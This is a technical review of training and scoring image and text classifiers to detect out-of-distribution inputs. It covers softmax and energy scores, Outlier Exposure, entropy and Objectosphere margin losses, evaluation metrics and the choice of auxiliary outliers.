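# Training classifiers with auxiliary outliers and squared hinge margins to detect out-of-distribution inputs

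## How a classifier's outputs are used to detect unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of a classifier's classes. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source and classes as the classifier's labelled training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Most classifiers are built on the assumption that every test input will belong to a class from training, which Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) call the closed-world assumption in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*. This assumption fails in use. Their examples are a diagnostic system that encounters a disease absent from its training data, and a self-driving car in an unfamiliar scene, which should hand control to a person.

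The simplest detectors use the outputs of a trained classifier without changing it. From 2018 on, researchers also trained classifiers for detection. They added outliers to the training data and a penalty to the loss that pushes a score in opposite directions for in-distribution examples and outliers. The scores and most of the evaluation measures come from the simpler detectors.

### Softmax and the largest probability

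A network that sorts images into K classes ends in K raw numbers, f₁(x) to f_K(x), known as logits. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of them all:

p(i | x) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

The K probabilities always add up to one, and none of them represents "none of these classes". A ten-class network given a picture of static must therefore divide all the probability among its ten classes, and it usually assigns most of it to one. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute this to the exponential in the softmax, which turns a modest difference in the logits into a large difference in probability. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%.

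Hendrycks and Gimpel nonetheless used that top probability, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), to score how in-distribution (ID) an input looks. A detector accepts the classifier's answer if the score is above a threshold and rejects the input if it is below. This can work even if the MSP is not an accurate probability, as long as it tends to be higher for ID inputs than for others. For example, a classifier for ten kinds of animal and vehicle gave photographs of scenes an average MSP of 72%, which is far too confident because none of its classes was correct. Yet when an ID image and a scene were paired at random, the ID image had the higher MSP about 95% of the time.

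### The energy score

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a different summary of the same logits:

E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

When the method works, this energy score is low for ID inputs and high for OOD inputs. The largest logit dominates the sum, so when it is much larger than the others, the energy is close to minus that logit. The general formula also includes a temperature that rescales the logits, but Liu and colleagues found that values above 1 made detection worse, so it is set to 1 here.

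The link to the MSP takes one line. Write f_max(x) for the largest logit and take the logarithm of its softmax probability:

log MSP(x) = f_max(x) − log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)) = f_max(x) + E(x)

The log of the MSP is therefore the energy plus the largest logit. On ID inputs, the energy tends to be lower and the largest logit higher, so the two differences push the sum in opposite directions. The MSP depends only on how far the largest logit exceeds the others, not on the logits' overall level. Adding 5 to every logit lowers the energy by 5 but leaves every probability unchanged. For example, if a three-class network gives one input the logits 10, 2 and 1 and another the logits 5, −3 and −4, both have an MSP of 0.9995, but their energies are about −10 and −5.

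Liu and colleagues give a real example of such a pair. One image comes from CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs they trained the classifier on, and the other from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The softmax confidences are 1.0 and 0.99, too close to help much in telling the images apart. The energies are −11.19 and −7.11, so by the identity the largest logits are roughly 11.2 and 7.1. This single example shows that such pairs can occur but doesn't show how often they do.

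Liu and colleagues argue that the level of the logits carries information because ordinary training lowers the energy of ID data. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is −log of the probability of the correct class, and this pushes the correct logit up. They also describe the energy as aligned with the probability density of the inputs. This argument is incomplete because cross-entropy depends only on the softmax probabilities. Adding the same constant to all the logits of an input leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss does not fix the energy of any particular input. The level after training is a by-product, though often a useful one. Liu and colleagues went on to train the energy directly, with two squared hinge penalties.

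### Three kinds of data

Training and testing a classifier with outliers requires three kinds of data. The classifier learns its classes from labelled in-distribution (ID) data, part of which is held out for testing. Auxiliary outliers are unlabelled examples that represent unfamiliar inputs during training, as in Outlier Exposure (OE), the method from *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018). Test outliers are used only after training, to measure how well the classifier detects unfamiliar inputs.

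If the auxiliary outliers used in training overlap with the test outliers, the test doesn't properly measure how well a classifier detects unfamiliar inputs. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about 40 methods, therefore requires that the two sets share no classes. The first version of OpenOOD broke this rule, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification. Version 1.5 also keeps the classes of the validation outliers, which researchers use to choose settings, out of the test.

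Some test outliers are much harder to detect than others. Near-OOD inputs resemble the training classes, as a photograph of a bottle resembles the object photographs in CIFAR-10. Far-OOD inputs, such as digits or textures, do not. Zhang and colleagues sort the test sets for CIFAR by content. Because ImageNet has so many classes, they sort its test sets by measured difficulty instead, and "near" there partly means "hard to detect". Covariate shift, by contrast, changes how an input looks but not its class, so a detector that rejects a blurry photograph of a dog has made a mistake.

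The same image datasets recur throughout this literature:

- **CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100**: 32×32 colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes, with no class in common. They are the usual ID data, and each also serves as near-OOD for the other.
- **SVHN**: photographs of house numbers, in ten digit classes.
- **MNIST**: handwritten digits.
- **Textures**: pictures of textures and patterns.
- **Places365**: photographs of scenes in 365 categories.
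- **LSUN**: ten kinds of scene, cut down to 32×32 by cropping (LSUN-Crop) or by shrinking (LSUN-Resize).
- **iSUN**: 8,925 scene photographs, shrunk to 32×32.
- **ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet**: photographs in 1,000 classes in the usual version, and a 200-class subset at 64×64.
- **80 Million Tiny Images**: 32×32 pictures from the web, the source of auxiliary outliers in the early CIFAR experiments.

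*CSI* (2020) traced artificial noise in LSUN-Resize images to a faulty resizing operation and proposed a simple measure of image smoothness to expose it. A detector can score well on such a dataset by picking up the noise rather than recognizing what the images show. Zhang and colleagues therefore exclude LSUN-Resize from their benchmark, but it is one of the six test sets in Liu and colleagues' main results.

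### Measuring a detector

A detector errs when it accepts an outlier or rejects an ID input, and moving the threshold trades one error for the other. For example, ranking 20 ID images and 20 outliers by score, from most to least ID-like, might put ten ID images first, then two outliers, then the other ten ID images, and finally the other 18 outliers.

FPR95 is the false positive rate when the true positive rate is fixed at 95%. A threshold that accepts 19 of the 20 ID images also accepts the two high-ranked outliers. That is two of the 20 outliers, so the FPR95 is 10%.

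AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random ID image ranks above a random outlier, with ties counting as half. Chance performance is 50%. In the ranking, two outliers each rank above ten ID images, so 20 of the 400 pairs of an ID image and an outlier are in the wrong order, and the AUROC is 95%.

AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on which group counts as positive. Computing it means going through the ranking from the positive end, recording the share of examples so far that are positive each time a positive example appears, and averaging those shares. AUPR is 94% with the ID images as positives and 97% with the outliers as positives. Its chance level is the proportion of positives in the test, so it also depends on the mix of ID images and outliers. With five times as many ID images, the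 same detector's AUPR changes to 99% and 93%, respectively.

FPR95 depends even more on the same choice. If the outliers are the positives, the threshold must flag 95% of them, and the false positives are ID images flagged by mistake. Flagging 19 of the 20 outliers means also flagging the ten lower-scoring ID images, so the FPR95 is 50%.

| Measure, same ranking | ID as positive | OOD as positive |
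|---|---|---|
| FPR95 | 10% | 50% |
| AUROC | 95% | 95% |
| AUPR, equal numbers | 94% | 97% |
| AUPR, five ID images per outlier | 99% | 93% |

The two central papers on outlier training define the positive class differently. Hendrycks and colleagues treat OOD as positive, while Liu and colleagues treat ID as positive, as Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) did in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. The two papers' FPR95 figures are therefore not comparable. Both report the MSP for a CIFAR-10 classifier with the same 5.16% test error. Against SVHN, the AUROCs are nearly identical, at 91.8% in Hendrycks and colleagues and 91.89% in Liu and colleagues, but the FPR95s are 28.8% and 48.49%. Against Textures, the AUROCs are 88.4% and 88.50%, and the FPR95s are 42.8% and 59.28%. The average AUPRs differ even more, at 59.16% and 97.92%, although the mix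 of test sets also differs for those averages.

Papers use both conventions. *What Information Matters?* (2026) defines FPR95 as the rate of ID samples taken for OOD, while *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts OOD samples taken for ID. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, calls OOD the positive class but sets the threshold so that 95% of ID data is correctly classified, which follows the convention that treats ID as positive. The label "positive" is therefore unreliable, and readers have to check which group the 95% refers to. In most papers it is the ID group.

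### Detection without outlier training

Post-hoc methods use an already trained classifier to score inputs. Liu and colleagues compared two such scores, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) and the energy, on a WideResNet classifier trained on CIFAR-10, treating in-distribution inputs as the positive class. All figures are percentages.

| Test outliers | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, energy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy |
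|---|---|---|---|---|
| iSUN | 56.03 | 33.68 | 89.83 | 92.62 |
| Places365 | 59.48 | 40.14 | 88.20 | 89.89 |
| Textures | 59.28 | 52.79 | 88.50 | 85.22 |
| SVHN | 48.49 | 35.59 | 91.89 | 90.96 |
| LSUN-Crop | 30.80 | 8.26 | 95.65 | 98.35 |
| LSUN-Resize | 52.15 | 27.58 | 91.37 | 94.24 |
| Average | 51.04 | 33.01 | 90.90 | 91.88 |

The energy score's advantage lies mostly around the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. It lowers average FPR95 by 18 points but raises average AUROC by only one. On Textures and SVHN, it accepts fewer outliers at that threshold, but overall it more often ranks an outlier as more familiar than an in-distribution input.

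ODIN, the post-hoc method of Liang and colleagues, keeps the softmax but divides the logits by a temperature of up to 1,000. It also alters each image slightly in the direction that raises its top probability, which tends to raise the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images. On a different network, a DenseNet, ODIN cut the FPR95 against cropped Tiny ImageNet images from 34.7% to 4.3%. But Liang and colleagues had tuned it on 1,000 images from each source of test outliers, and such images aren't available in advance in real use. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, ODIN's FPR95 averaged 35.71%, slightly worse than that of the energy score, which needs no tuning.

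The energy score's lead was even smaller in later tests. Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller standard network, ResNet-18, three times on CIFAR-10. On near-OOD sets, the MSP reached an AUROC of 88.03% and the energy score reached 87.58%. On far-OOD sets, the MSP reached 90.73% and the energy score 91.21%. These gaps of about half a point are no larger than the spread between training runs. On ImageNet with 1,000 classes, the energy score reached 89.47% on far-OOD sets, compared with 85.23% for the MSP, but both reached about 76% on near-OOD sets. No method in the benchmark performed best in every test.

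Both scores also miss many outliers. At the threshold that keeps 95% of ID images, the energy score misclassifies a third of Liu and colleagues' outliers as ID when the ID data is CIFAR-10, and 73.60% when it is CIFAR-100.

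## Auxiliary outliers and the first margin penalties, 2018

A detector that reuses an ordinary classifier depends on the scores its training happens to produce. In late 2018, three papers added outliers and a penalty to the training. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using an Ensemble of Self Supervised Leave-out Classifiers* (Vyas, Jammalamadaka and colleagues, 2018) set a margin on the entropy of the softmax probabilities. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) set one on the length of the feature vector from which a network computes its logits. Hendrycks and colleagues applied Outlier Exposure (OE) to classifiers without a margin, but used one for a model that estimates how probable an image is.

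### A margin on entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a classifier spreads its probability over the K classes:

H(x) = −Σᵢ p(i | x) log p(i | x)

It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when every class has an equal share. Confident answers therefore have low entropy. Vyas and colleagues added a penalty on the difference between two average entropies to the usual cross-entropy loss:

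L = mean over ID examples of [−log p(y | x)] + β · max(0, m + H̄_in − H̄_out)

Here y is the correct class, H̄_in and H̄_out are the average entropies of the ID examples and the outliers, m is the margin and β is the weight of the penalty. They set m to 0.4 and give no value for β. If the ID examples average 0.1 and the outliers 0.3, the penalty before weighting is 0.2. Once the outliers average 0.5, the penalty is zero and only the classification loss changes the network.

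The margin is small compared with the possible range of entropy, which reaches 2.08 for an eight-class network and 4.38 for an 80-class network, using natural logarithms. Vyas and colleagues used a margin because raising the entropy of the outliers without limit led to overfitting. In a test on CIFAR-100, the margin lowered FPR95 from 50.70% to 22.95% and raised classification accuracy from 72.99% to 80.01%, compared with maximising the difference in entropy.

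The hinge acts on averages, so it can be satisfied while some outliers still get confident predictions. It also sets a target only for the gap in average entropy between the two groups, not for either group's own entropy.

Vyas and colleagues took their outliers from the labelled training data. They divided the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 at random into five groups of 20 and trained five classifiers, each of which learned 80 classes and treated a different group of 20 as outliers. At test time, an image goes through all five networks, and the detection score averages their top probabilities and negative entropies. An image from a training class should score higher than a true outlier because four of the five networks were trained to recognise its class. Like ODIN, the method uses a temperature of 1,000 and alters each image slightly.

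The table compares the ensemble with ODIN on CIFAR-100. The figures are FPR95 in percent, with ID inputs as the positive class, so lower is better.

| Test outliers | DenseNet, ODIN | DenseNet, ensemble | Wide ResNet, ODIN | Wide ResNet, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 17.30 | 8.29 | 43.90 | 9.17 |
| Tiny ImageNet, shrunk | 44.30 | 20.52 | 55.90 | 24.53 |
| LSUN-Crop | 17.60 | 14.69 | 39.60 | 14.22 |
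| LSUN-Resize | 44.00 | 16.23 | 56.50 | 16.53 |
| Uniform noise | 0.50 | 79.73 | 0.10 | 99.90 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.20 | 38.52 | 1.00 | 98.26 |

The ensemble did better on every set of photographs and far worse on noise. Vyas and colleagues call the noise results "slightly worse", which seems too mild for a detector that accepts 99.9% of uniform noise. The noise results also depended heavily on which classes each network left out. Over five random divisions of the classes, the Wide ResNet's FPR95 on uniform noise averaged 47.67% with a standard deviation of 47.19 points, compared with a standard deviation of 2.21 points on the cropped Tiny ImageNet images.

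The loss accounts for only part of the improvement over ODIN. Vyas and colleagues compare an ensemble of five networks with ODIN's single network, and the ensemble's FPR95 on iSUN rises from 22.95% to 53.51% when the input images are not altered. They also chose their settings on iSUN, so their comparisons of different losses and scores all use outliers that had already influenced the design.

In one of those comparisons, Vyas and colleagues spread each family of similar classes across the five groups instead of dividing the classes at random, so every network had outliers closely related to classes it was learning. FPR95 rose from 22.95% to 40.16%. Outliers that closely resemble the ID data may therefore help less than randomly chosen ones, though this is a single comparison.

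### A margin on feature length

Dhamija and colleagues worked on open-set recognition, in which a classifier must classify inputs from known classes and reject all others. They divided the inputs to be rejected into "known unknowns", which are available during training and correspond to auxiliary outliers, and "unknown unknowns", which appear only at test time.

Their first loss, the Entropic Open-Set loss, leaves the cross-entropy unchanged for known classes and gives auxiliary outliers a uniform target:

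- for an example of known class c: J_E(x) = −log p(c | x)
- for an auxiliary outlier: J_E(x) = −(1/K) Σᵢ log p(i | x)

The second line is smallest when all K probabilities are equal. The idea is that nothing is known about the class of such an input, so the network should not favour any class.

A network turns an image into a feature vector F(x) in the layer before the logits. It computes each logit as the product of F(x) with a weight vector for that class, usually plus a constant called a bias. In an ordinary network trained on MNIST digits, known test images also had longer feature vectors, with an average length of 94.90 compared with 32.27 for unknown ones. Dhamija and colleagues set out to widen this difference.

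Their first theorem connects feature length to the uniform target. If the network has no biases, the logit for class c is W_c · F(x). When F(x) is the zero vector, every logit is zero, every probability is 1/K, and the Entropic Open-Set loss of an outlier is at its minimum. Any nonzero feature vector that gives all classes the same logit, if one exists, also minimizes the loss, whatever its length, but a small change to a long vector can make the probabilities very unequal.

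The Objectosphere loss removes the other minima by adding a term for length:

- for a known class: J_R(x) = J_E(x) + λ · max(ξ − ‖F(x)‖, 0)²
- for an auxiliary outlier: J_R(x) = J_E(x) + λ · ‖F(x)‖²

The second theorem states that, for an outlier, this loss is smallest only at F(x) = 0. This is because the zero vector minimises J_E and is the only vector that minimises the squared length, so it is the only one that minimises their sum. The theorem covers outliers used in training, but experiments are needed to test whether unseen kinds of outlier will also get short vectors.

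A squared hinge penalizes known examples whose feature vectors are shorter than the margin ξ. With ξ = 10, the penalty before weighting is 9 for a vector of length 7, 1 for length 9, and zero for length 10 or more. The gradient of the penalty shrinks as the length approaches ξ. For outliers, any length above zero adds to the loss. Energy fine-tuning, introduced in 2020, applies the squared hinge to the energy score and gives outliers a margin as well.

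Dhamija and colleagues tested the losses in two settings. In the first, a small network with a two-dimensional feature vector learned to classify the ten MNIST digits, with handwritten letters from NIST as auxiliary outliers. The test outliers were Devanagari characters, characters from the NotMNIST dataset, and CIFAR-10 photographs. In the second, a ResNet-18 learned to classify CIFAR-10. Half of the broad categories of CIFAR-100 supplied auxiliary outliers, and the other half, along with SVHN, supplied test outliers.

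The table gives the percentage of known test images that the network both accepts and classifies correctly when the threshold lets through one unknown image in 1,000. This threshold is much stricter than those used for FPR95. "Extra class" means a network with an additional output for outliers, and "scaled" means that the detector multiplies the softmax probability by the feature length.

| Known classes | Test outliers | Plain softmax | Extra class | Entropic Open-Set | Objectosphere | Objectosphere, scaled |
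|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Devanagari | 0.00 | 44.02 | 87.46 | 91.08 | – |
| MNIST | NotMNIST | 33.97 | 71.79 | 85.78 | 89.65 | – |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 86.17 | 95.46 | 97.87 | 97.35 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 29.49 | 30.22 | 23.38 | 33.87 | 38.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, other half | 7.06 | 15.98 | 17.76 | 18.66 | 25.84 |

For digits, most of the improvement comes from the uniform target. The length penalty adds about four points on the two sets of characters and subtracts half a point on photographs. Dhamija and colleagues also report that with some random starting weights, the Entropic Open-Set loss did as well as Objectosphere or better. This may be because, in their measurements, the uniform target alone shortened the average feature vector of unknown inputs from 32.27 to 1.50, leaving little for the penalty to shorten. The penalty mainly lengthened the vectors of known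 digits, from an average of 50.14 to 76.80.

The length penalty mattered more in the harder task. Against SVHN, the uniform target alone did worse than a plain classifier trained without outliers, and only the versions with the length penalty beat the extra-class method. Even the best version correctly accepted barely a quarter of CIFAR-10 images when the outliers were unseen CIFAR-100 classes.

Objectosphere requires values for both ξ and λ. Dhamija and colleagues suggest training on half of the outlier classes, testing on the other half and keeping the values that work best, which adds computation. In *Open-Set Face Recognition with Maximal Entropy and Objectosphere Loss* (2023), Vareto, Linghu and colleagues used ξ = 1 and λ = 0.01 in a small network on top of a fixed face recogniser. On surveillance photographs from a university campus, with a threshold that accepted 1% of unknown faces,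 their best-performing recogniser with Objectosphere identified 72.4% of enrolled people. It identified 66.0% when the small network was trained with ordinary softmax, and 70.1% without the small network.

The Objectosphere loss has also worked on data other than images. *Raman spectroscopy in open world learning settings using the Objectosphere approach* (2021) used it to identify 20 amino acids from the light they scatter. It produced 89% fewer inconclusive outcomes than the Entropic Open-Set loss.

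### Outlier Exposure

Hendrycks and colleagues started from a general recipe that leaves the choice of penalty open. A model f has some original loss L, and training minimises

E over ID pairs (x, y) of [ L(f(x), y) + λ · E over auxiliary outliers x′ of [ L_OE(f(x′), f(x), y) ] ]

E here stands for an average, not for energy. The outlier loss L_OE may depend on the outlier alone or compare it with an ID example, and its form depends on the score that the detector will use. For a classifier scored by its maximum softmax probability (MSP), it is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution:

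L_OE = −(1/K) Σᵢ log p(i | x′)

Dhamija and colleagues use the same expression for outliers in the Entropic Open-Set loss. The two methods differ mainly in the data and the weight λ, which Hendrycks and colleagues set to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text.

The term has no margin. For ten classes, its minimum is log 10, or about 2.30. An outlier with a top probability of 0.91 and 0.01 for every other class has a loss of 4.15. With a top probability of 0.19 and 0.09 for every other class, the loss is 2.33, which is close to the minimum, but training still pushes the probabilities towards equality. The gradient with respect to each logit is p(i | x′) − 1/K, so it shrinks gradually and is zero for every logit only when the probabilities are exactly uniform.

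Written in terms of logits, the same term is

L_OE = log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x′)) − (1/K) Σᵢ fᵢ(x′)

The first part is minus the energy score, and the second is the average logit. A constant added to every logit cancels out, as in ordinary cross-entropy, so OE makes an outlier's logits equal without setting its energy to a particular value.

For most image experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a trained classifier for ten epochs, or passes through the ID data. The auxiliary outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images for the SVHN and CIFAR classifiers, and from a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes for the Tiny ImageNet and Places365 classifiers. The table gives percentages averaged over the test outliers, and OOD inputs are the positive class for FPR95.

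| ID data | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, with OE | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, with OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.3 | 0.1 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9 | 9.5 | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7 | 38.5 | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3 | 14.0 | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| Places365 | 63.5 | 28.2 | 66.5 | 90.6 |

Text classifiers improved as much. Training with Wikipedia sentences as outliers raised AUROC from 82.7% to 97.7% for a classifier of newsgroup posts and from 82.1% to 99.3% for a classifier of questions.

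OE helped less on near-OOD images than on images overall. It raised the AUROC of a CIFAR-100 classifier tested against CIFAR-10 only from 75.4% to 75.7%, and that of a Places365 classifier tested on 69 other kinds of scene from 61.5% to 63.1%. Artificial images raise the averages. For CIFAR-100, three of the eight test sets are noise or computer-generated blobs, on which OE reached at least 93%. Its average AUROC was 83.5% on the five sets of photographs, compared with 87.9% over all eight sets.

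Fine-tuning raised the CIFAR-10 classifier's error on ordinary test images only from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training from scratch with outliers reduced the error to 4.26% and gave an FPR95 of 6.15%, compared with 9.50% for fine-tuning. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned in most experiments because it takes less time and memory.

Some drawbacks of OE do not show up on ordinary test images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compared two ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10, one trained normally and one with OE. OE lowered accuracy by over 10% on images with covariate shift. Training a network to be uncertain about a wide variety of unfamiliar images can evidently make it worse at recognising familiar objects when they look different.

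The choice of score after training also affects detection. Since OE trains all the probabilities on outliers towards 1/K, Hendrycks and colleagues also scored inputs by their cross-entropy from the uniform distribution, which takes every class into account instead of only the top one. For the Tiny ImageNet classifier, this reduced average FPR95 from 13.99% to 7.45%. Against Gaussian noise, it raised AUROC from 76.5% to 97.1%.

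### A margin between pairs of images

Hendrycks and colleagues also applied OE to PixelCNN++, a network that estimates the probability of an image pixel by pixel and has no classes. Its score is the negative log-likelihood, nll(x), divided by the number of pixels. Unfamiliar images should have a low probability and therefore a high score.

A PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 usually gave house numbers from SVHN lower anomaly scores than CIFAR-10 images. Its AUROC for detecting the house numbers was 15.8%, far below the 50% of random guessing.

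The remedy was a hinge on pairs of one ID image and one auxiliary outlier:

max(0, pixels + nll(x_in) − nll(x_out))

The margin equals the number of pixels, so the penalty is zero only when the outlier's score per pixel exceeds the ID image's by at least 1. If the ID image scores 3.0 per pixel, an outlier that scores 3.4 per pixel incurs a penalty of 0.6 times the number of pixels, and one that scores 4.0 or more incurs none.

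Two epochs of fine-tuning with this loss gave the following results, in percent, with OOD inputs as the positive class.

| Test outliers | FPR95, before | FPR95, with OE | AUROC, before | AUROC, with OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 98.8 | 86.9 | 15.8 | 75.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.1 | 89.8 | 52.4 | 68.5 |
| Textures | 96.8 | 48.9 | 69.4 | 88.8 |
| Places365 | 86.1 | 50.3 | 74.8 | 89.3 |
| LSUN | 76.9 | 43.2 | 76.4 | 90.9 |
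| Average of all eight sets | 66.6 | 46.4 | 65.8 | 83.7 |

The loss corrected the ranking of most SVHN images, but their scores still overlapped heavily with those of CIFAR-10 images. A threshold that flags 95% of SVHN images would also flag 86.9% of CIFAR-10 images. The average AUROC was 83.7%, well below the 97.8% of a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with OE.

Like the entropy penalty of Vyas and colleagues, this hinge constrains only a difference. Raising both images' scores by the same amount leaves it unchanged, so training does not determine where a threshold should lie. In Objectosphere, by contrast, each known example must reach a fixed level ξ on its own, and outliers have a fixed target of zero.

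### Separating training outliers from test outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues defined the auxiliary set as disjoint from the test outliers. They removed every CIFAR picture from 80 Million Tiny Images, and every image in the usual 1,000-class version of ImageNet from the large version. They do not describe filtering out other pictures of the subjects in CIFAR.

They chose λ with the same caution, using a third group of outliers made for validation, whereas Liang and colleagues had tuned ODIN on each source of test outliers. Besides uniform noise, this group contained damaged ID images: averages of two pictures, pictures cut into 16 squares and rearranged, and pictures with speckles, shifted colour channels or inverted colours. They kept λ low enough to have a negligible effect on classification accuracy.

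*Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes OE as allowing the auxiliary and test outliers to overlap, which contradicts the original definition. The paper's benchmark nonetheless requires auxiliary outliers to come from the far-OOD datasets when the test uses near-OOD datasets, and vice versa.

How much an overlap inflates results probably depends on the task. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) measured this effect for detectors trained on street scenes with artificial objects painted into them. Of the 90 kinds of object, 20 also occurred in the test sets. Removing those 20 lowered one detector's performance by at most 1.5 percentage points, and removing 20 kinds that did not occur in the test sets lowered it by less than one point. The paper attributes both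 losses to reduced variety, which fits the small difference between them.

### Noise, synthetic images and real photographs

The easiest outliers to make are ID images with added noise. Hendrycks and colleagues tried them, but the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other outliers.

They also tested images from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. An earlier method by Kimin Lee and colleagues uses a GAN to generate images near the boundary between a classifier's classes and trains the classifier to give uncertain predictions on them. Hendrycks and colleagues used the published code to train a CIFAR-10 classifier this way. AUROC rose from 88.1% to 89.6%, but FPR95 worsened from 32.3% to 37.3%. Fine-tuning the same network with real outliers improved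 AUROC to 97.2% and FPR95 to 11.8%. For CIFAR-100, AUROC was 67.2% without GAN images or real outliers, 69.3% with GAN images, and 77.9% after adding real outliers.

The comparison puts the GAN at some disadvantage. Lee's group obtained the GAN's published results by tuning a separate network for each source of test outliers, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues used the default settings and a single network for all sources. The second setup is the fairer test of detecting unknown outliers.

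### Diversity and size

Auxiliary outliers need to be varied, even when they are real images. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from a growing number of CIFAR-100 classes and measured the average AUPR, with OOD inputs as the positive class.

| CIFAR-100 classes used as outliers | Average AUPR |
|---|---|
| 10 | 78.5% |
| 30 | 85.1% |
| 50 | 85.3% |

Adding outlier classes beyond the first 50 barely helped. In the main experiments, the CIFAR-10 classifier reached 59.2% without outliers and 90.5% with 80 Million Tiny Images as outliers. The first ten classes thus account for much of the improvement, and the first 30 for nearly all of what CIFAR-100 can provide. Using the ten CIFAR-10 classes as outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier was hardly better than using no outliers.

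These tests do not fully separate diversity from size, because adding classes also adds images, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not report holding the total constant. Their other results suggest that the number of images matters less than diversity. Many experiments used only about 1% of the images in 80 Million Tiny Images because fine-tuning was brief. Limiting the auxiliary set to 50,000 images, as many as in the CIFAR-100 training set but from a much more varied source, made a negligible difference.

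The exact source of the auxiliary outliers mattered little for text. For a classifier of film reviews, replacing Wikipedia sentences with books from Project Gutenberg changed the average AUROC from 89.3% to 90.1%.

Varied outliers are not always available. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of monitoring factory machines by sound. Recordings of machines working normally are plentiful, but faults are rare, so varied recordings of them are hard to collect. Translation from a less widely spoken language poses the same problem. In such cases, only a small auxiliary set is available for training the detector.

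### Closeness and shortcuts

The auxiliary outliers don't need to resemble the test outliers. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained an SVHN classifier with photographs from the web, its FPR95 on emojis and icons, which look nothing like those photographs, fell from 11.4% to 0.3%. In a preliminary experiment, the same kind of photographs raised the AUPR of an MNIST classifier from 94.2% to 97.0%.

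Training with auxiliary outliers does not help with every kind of unfamiliar input. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, OE helped a CIFAR-10 classifier on most test sets but not on MNIST, which the paper attributes to the large difference between digits and natural images. In experiments with digits, Dhamija and colleagues found that training with handwritten letters as outliers made the network robust to CIFAR photographs, but training with CIFAR photographs did not make it robust to letters.

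That asymmetry suggests that the distance between the auxiliary outliers and the ID data matters. Letters resemble digits, so rejecting them requires learning what distinguishes a digit from other handwriting. Photographs are so different from digits that almost any feature will separate them. This is consistent with the MNIST result of Hendrycks and colleagues, because training on easy outliers can improve average detection over many test sets while barely improving it on the hardest one.

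Outliers that are too easy to tell apart from ID data encourage shortcuts. If only the outlier texts contained certain formatting marks, for example, a network could achieve a low OE loss by detecting those marks without learning anything else about unfamiliar text. Hendrycks and colleagues got weaker detectors when they did not first make the outlier texts look more like the ID texts. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes the same problem for images. When the auxiliary outliers come from a different dataset, a model tends to learn the differences in appearance between the datasets. The SCOOD benchmark counters this by mixing ID images into the unlabelled auxiliary set, so that a model can no longer tell whether an image is ID from its source alone.

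Vareto and colleagues wanted to recognise the faces of enrolled people in IJB-C, a difficult collection in which many test pictures are blurred or low-resolution. They first used outliers from another collection, LFW, which consists mostly of good, nearly frontal photographs. With one face recogniser, the Objectosphere loss then identified 26.3% of enrolled people when 1% of unknown faces were accepted, compared with 32.6% for training without outliers. When they took the outliers from other people in IJB-C instead, the methods trained with outliers did better than those trained without. However, some of those people also appeared as unknown faces in the test, so Vareto and colleagues present this result as an upper reference point.

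Taking the ID data and auxiliary outliers from one source makes the problem harder without solving it. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used 100 ImageNet classes as ID data and 800 others as auxiliary outliers. OE reached an average AUROC of 85.78% with an FPR95 of 69.17%. The paper's method reduced FPR95 to 63.57%, but its AUROC was five points lower.

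Hendrycks and colleagues tried giving more weight to the outliers that the classifier currently handled worst. This improved detection of the hardest test outliers but made detection of noise slightly worse. A useful auxiliary set therefore seems to need some outliers close to the ID data and a wide variety of others.

### The alternative of a reject class

A simpler way to use auxiliary outliers is to add a "none of the above" class to the classifier and train it with ordinary cross-entropy. Object detectors have long included such a class for background regions. Hendrycks and colleagues found that OE also improved these classifiers, but that they were still worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs than classifiers with only the ordinary classes.

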